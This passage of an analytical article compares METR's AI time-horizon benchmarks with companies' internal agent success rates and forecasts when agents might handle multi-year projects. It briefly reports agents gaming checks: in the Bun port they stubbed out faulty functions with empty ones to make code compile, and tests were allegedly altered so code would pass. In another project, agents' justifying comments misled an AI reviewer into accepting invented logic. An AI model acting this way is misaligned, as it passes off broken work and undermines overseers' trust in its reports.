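The same report found that researchers increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers moved on to harder work whenever a new model could handle the old work, the success rate could stay flat while the agents got much better. OpenAI could test for this by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March, with the company's code restored to its state at the time.

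### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Google published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but it covers only one period. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that take about nine minutes.

He compares these times with the 80% time horizons expected from the models' general benchmark scores, using the rule that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the horizon. The expected horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one found there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long. These gaps are his main evidence against METR's chart.

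OpenAI's two October success rates alone give nearly the same figure as Naam's 16 minutes. A curve through them reaches 80% at about 17 minutes, although Naam's figure includes some adjustments in the agents' favour. The same curve reaches 50% at about 2.4 hours. METR's November estimate of the 50% horizon for the best models was a working week, about 17 times as long, so the gap is smaller at 50% success than at 80%, but still large.

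The difference between 16 and nine minutes is much less informative, and it does not mean that OpenAI has the better agents. Naam describes an adjustment only for the OpenAI figure, and the two companies gave their agents different work.

One reply to Naam is that METR's times are for newcomers. Naam mentions estimates that an expert can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates describe such experts, a tenfold difference would shrink the gap at 80% success from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, and the gap at 50% from a factor of 17 to about 1.7.

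This is a good reply to the claim that METR's measurements are wrong. But ten times faster is the upper end of the estimates, and if insiders are only three times faster, gaps of factors of about 11 and six remain. The reply also doesn't help an employer who has read "one week" on METR's chart and wants to give an agent a week of an experienced employee's work.

Another reply is that researchers often write vague or impossible requests, which benchmark designers would exclude. Naam has adjusted the OpenAI figure for this and for faults in the agents' tools. A rough calculation supports his view that the adjustment isn't decisive. If one request in ten was impossible regardless of length, the success rate on the rest would fall to 80% at about 28 minutes instead of 17. Most jobs also involve working out what a colleague meant.

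Anthropic's experience suggests that agents can handle some vagueness in a task. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The figure isn't broken down by task length, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

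The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain. The nine-hour estimate comes from extending a rule of thumb, while the version of METR's chart he reproduces ends with an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so Naam seems right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a job one can safely give an agent at work, but "33 times" is too precise.

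OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, an agent working alone would complete about 18% of three-day tasks, so a system with that success rate would need a good deal of human direction.

### Is the gap growing?

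Naam also argues that AI performance on real work is falling further behind performance on benchmarks. The difference in speed between insiders and newcomers can't explain this. If insiders are always ten times faster, the horizon measured in their time is ten times shorter at every date, but it doubles just as often.

OpenAI's own figures allow a comparison. According to TechRadar, the company's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, the time horizon should therefore double about every 3.7 months, which is very close to METR's estimate of 3.6. Curves through the March and October success rates give these horizons:

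| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The index implies almost fourfold growth over seven months. At 50% success, the horizon at work doubled about every five months, which is slower but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly changed, and Naam found much the same at 80% for June to October.

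The 80% figures deserve less weight because they come from extending the curves to tasks much shorter than two hours. The flattening that Kwa warned about also lowers them, because success rose proportionally more on the long tasks. If researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, both horizons would understate progress.

If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, as in OpenAI's records, it would take about four years to go from 2.4 hours to a working year. That is more than twice as long as on METR's benchmark figures, which give about 20 months. Neither forecast is based on data from year-long tasks.

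### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has released less detailed success rates than OpenAI, but it let an outside group, METR, study its internal data for about 11 weeks and conduct around 15 interviews with its staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The main result, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

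METR thinks that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

This is strong evidence that benchmark progress has sped up, but it doesn't settle whether that progress carries over to real work, which is what Naam disputes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also understate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

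METR's findings about whether AI assists with research or does it on its own are more relevant to long work. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

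In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole may not have become 12 times faster. If agents sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the company would finish all its work only about twice as fast.

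Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The lack of payment makes METR's judgment more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

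### Who has the ideas

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said that people came up with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra and models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

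These researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on long tasks, because a failed attempt can waste little of the researcher's time. If writing a request and checking the result takes half an hour, delegating a six-hour task with a 35% chance of success saves 1.6 hours on average. The saving disappears if the agent's mistakes are hard to find, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

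Long projects also depend on decisions that researchers seldom delegate to agents. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning still made up a minimal share in August. Its records therefore contain very few attempts by an agent to decide what a team should work on for the next year.

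## Work that takes people months or years

OpenAI's published success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours. A few projects in software and mathematics have used AI for work that would have taken people months or years.

### Rewriting Bun and GitHub's Copilot

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in a programming language called Zig, and by May 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory that another language, Rust, can catch automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the whole program in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the project well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes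 Claude.

Sumner made the big decisions. He chose to attempt the rewrite, to convert everything at once, and to copy the old design closely instead of improving it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, the agents at one point interfered with each other's unsaved work, and when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones.

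About 64 agents ran at a time, and each handled a small piece of the project, so none had to keep track of all of it. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The average file had about 370 lines.

The agents could also find out quickly what still needed work. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among the agents. Bun's programmers had already written about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version into the main project once every test passed on all six platforms.

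Some mistakes got past the tests. Sumner lists 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says only that no tests were skipped or deleted. Some changes may have been reasonable, since one old test expected an error on very deeply nested text that the Rust version could handle.

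Finishing the port took much longer than 11 days. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found no numbered release by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Bun's coding bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting for approval, almost twice as many as on 9 July. But people were already using the new version. Willison (2026) found signs of it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Sumner says Claude Code has included it since 17 June.

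GitHub converted the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, or batches of changes submitted for review. Unlike Sumner, Toub replaced one component at a time, and the team released 135 versions along the way (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Toub estimates that the work cost about $120,000 and took three weeks of his own time, and he thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

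GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other software. Even with their review, nobody read all 800,000 lines.

### Why an existing program helps

Both projects started from a working program, so agents could compare the new version with the old one as often as needed, without asking anyone what the software should do. Danjou explains in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* that a port repeats decisions people have already made. For Bun, that meant five years of decisions. Developers of a new product have to make those decisions themselves, and Engineer's Codex points out that they often do so by trial and error. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss behaviour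 that nobody wrote down.

A project by the developer Maurice Heumann went badly until he added an exact check of the AI agents' work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how he had the agents reconstruct the source code of a 2009 shooting game from the finished program. After a month the code was easy to read but wrong, and the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. An AI reviewer had accepted the code because it had no objective standard and was misled by the other agents' comments justifying their changes. Heumann then had a script compare each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. After three months the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched exactly. Heumann made other changes too, such as deleting the agents' comments, but the check probably mattered most.

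Agents did less well on a project with no finished program to match. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had them build a web browser largely from scratch. They wrote more than a million lines of code within weeks. The browser could display real websites but had many bugs. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a maintainer of an existing browser engine who called the code "a tangle of spaghetti". The models were older than the one Sumner used, which may explain part of the difference. By late July, according to Lockwood, nobody had changed the browser's code for months, so the project offers no evidence about how well agents could maintain such a program for years.

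Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours. When agents ported Bun in May, METR's longest usable horizon was about 16 hours. Redwood Research's estimate for easily checked software is about 20 times METR's horizon, which would still be only 320 hours. A single agent's horizon can therefore greatly understate what a supervised group can do if the work splits into small pieces and the tests are good. This supports Cotra's argument about dividing long projects. It also suggests that short benchmarks are useful for predicting this kind of work, because agents that can translate a 370-line file and repair a failing test have most of the skills a port needs, though building a product that nobody has specified yet would take many other skills.

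### Mathematics problems that stayed open for decades

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

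A problem can stay open for fifty years without needing fifty years of work. For much of that time hardly anyone may be working on it, and the people who do may be trying ideas that can't succeed. Mathematicians may be stuck for lack of a single idea, and once someone has it, the proof may take an afternoon to write. A task's length is also different from its difficulty, since a clerk can spend a year copying records without meeting one hard step.

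METR's method can't assign a human completion time to an open problem, because it uses the times of people who succeeded. Counting the years a problem stayed open instead would produce absurd time horizons. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was open for 167 years, or about 330,000 working hours for one mathematician. Yet none of the models that Epoch AI tested that autumn met its employee standard on any task.

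One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof relies on many ideas people had considered but never combined. A model trained on most of the literature can try such combinations quickly, which may be why a single run sometimes succeeds where people had failed for decades.

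A success rate of one in eleven is excellent when a failed attempt uses only computing time and a reliable check identifies the successes. It would be too low for products that take three years to develop, because no company could start eleven of them and keep the one that worked.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis took longer than a single run. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and near the end Claude far surpassed him. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and two groups of experts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed it the next day. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it.

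The six weeks of connected work on an unsolved question were more like ordinary long research than a software port is, because there was no original to copy. But the goal never changed and Lean could check every deduction, two advantages that researchers in most fields lack.

Other recent results in mathematics also took more than one short run. Quanta Magazine describes how 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions Anthropic's translation of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which was more like the Bun port because a proof already existed.

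### Extrapolating to a three-year project

No agent ran a three-year project by itself in any of these cases. A forecaster can estimate when one might by extending METR's trend. If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will reach 6,000 hours, or about three working years, after d × log₂(6,000/H) months.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---:|---:|---|
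| 16 hours (May 2026) | 3.6 months | 31 | December 2028 |
| 16 hours (May 2026) | 7 months | 60 | May 2031 |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 26 | January 2029 |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 7 months | 51 | February 2031 |
| 2.4 hours (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 5 months | 56 | June 2031 |

METR's newest estimate of about 40 hours would have to double about 7.2 times to reach 6,000 hours. The date it gets there depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point, since overestimating today's horizon by a factor of two delays that date by only one doubling. A seven-month doubling time remains plausible, because the doubling time was still 196 days when METR (2026) refitted the whole trend since 2019 with its January measurements.

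These dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the 80% horizon stays at a twelfth of the 50% horizon, as METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, an 80% chance would take another 3.6 doublings. That would add 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. METR also measures task length by how long a newcomer would take. At the upper end of the estimates Naam mentions, a newcomer would take ten times as long as an experienced employee. If that held for three years of an experienced employee's work, the dates would be another 12 or 23 months later.

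The calculation also assumes that the project resembles METR's tasks. Sumner estimated that the Bun port was also a 6,000-hour project, and agents did it under supervision more than two years before the earliest date in the table. Agents might not be able to do a project whose goals keep changing until well after the latest date.

Another assumption is that the trend will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus likens extending the trend to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting it to reach a trillion pounds. He thinks progress could run into shortages of energy or chips, or slow down in fields where formal checks don't apply. He also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that tasks of a day or two leave out the projects lasting months or years that software engineers oversee.

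The baby comparison shows that the doubling has to stop eventually, but not when. A person's weight doubles only four or five times between birth and adulthood, while the longest time horizon has already doubled about 16 times since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. Another seven doublings are quite possible. Marcus's point about formal checks is stronger, because computers could check so much of the work in both the Bun port and the Riemann proof.

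### What a three-year horizon would mean

Even if the trend continues, it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. Kwa pointed out in his January note for METR that all of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the entire job with no feedback. METR's data can't show which, because none of its tasks involved repeated interaction with a person.

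Measuring such a horizon directly would be almost impossible. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. A single three-year task would therefore require about 12 years of paid work, and the models being tested would be obsolete before anyone finished.

### Growth faster than exponential

Kwa thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. A fully general AI could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster and faster.

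This argument requires an AI that succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length. METR's professionals fail at many long tasks, so an AI only as reliable as they are could still have a finite horizon. Forecasters also can't use the argument to predict when the faster growth will begin.

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to how soon the horizon reaches a given length. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 6,000 hours in about 19 months and becomes infinite after 36. If each takes 10% longer, the horizon takes about 36 months to reach 6,000 hours.

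The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has the same sensitivity. Its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter controls how much faster than exponentially the horizon grows. Kwa says changing this parameter can move the date of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. The drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single change to a faster steady rate. If the doublings in 2027 also take about 3.6 months, a steady rate will look more likely.

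Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives another reason why horizons might grow faster. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. The two are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours but can diverge quickly for longer tasks, which are easier to divide among people. If AI's horizon grows steadily in team time, its horizon in one person's time will rise sharply once it reaches those longer tasks. The Bun port fits this idea, but a mathematician who needs to work on one conjecture for a year may not be able to share the work.

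### How earlier forecasts have done

METR's original paper extended the seven-month trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A horizon of 40 hours is about two doublings short of that, so a working month would arrive in mid-2027 at the recent rate or early 2028 at the seven-month rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in March 2025, the seven-month trend would have given about six hours by November 2026, but METR's estimate was more than six times as long.

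In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, and raised this one to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, proportionally closer to her first forecast than to her second. She was right to raise her forecast, but she probably raised it too far. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, and Cotra had doubted that it could measure such long horizons.

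Experts have underestimated AI on individual projects too. Sumner didn't expect the Bun port to work when he started. In August, Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof came about three months later. Keating had thought he would never see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved.

One of Marcus's predictions has held up better. In May he expected Claude Mythos to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, later completed 15.8%. Test suites and proof checkers can't determine whether a paying client would accept an animation or a building design.
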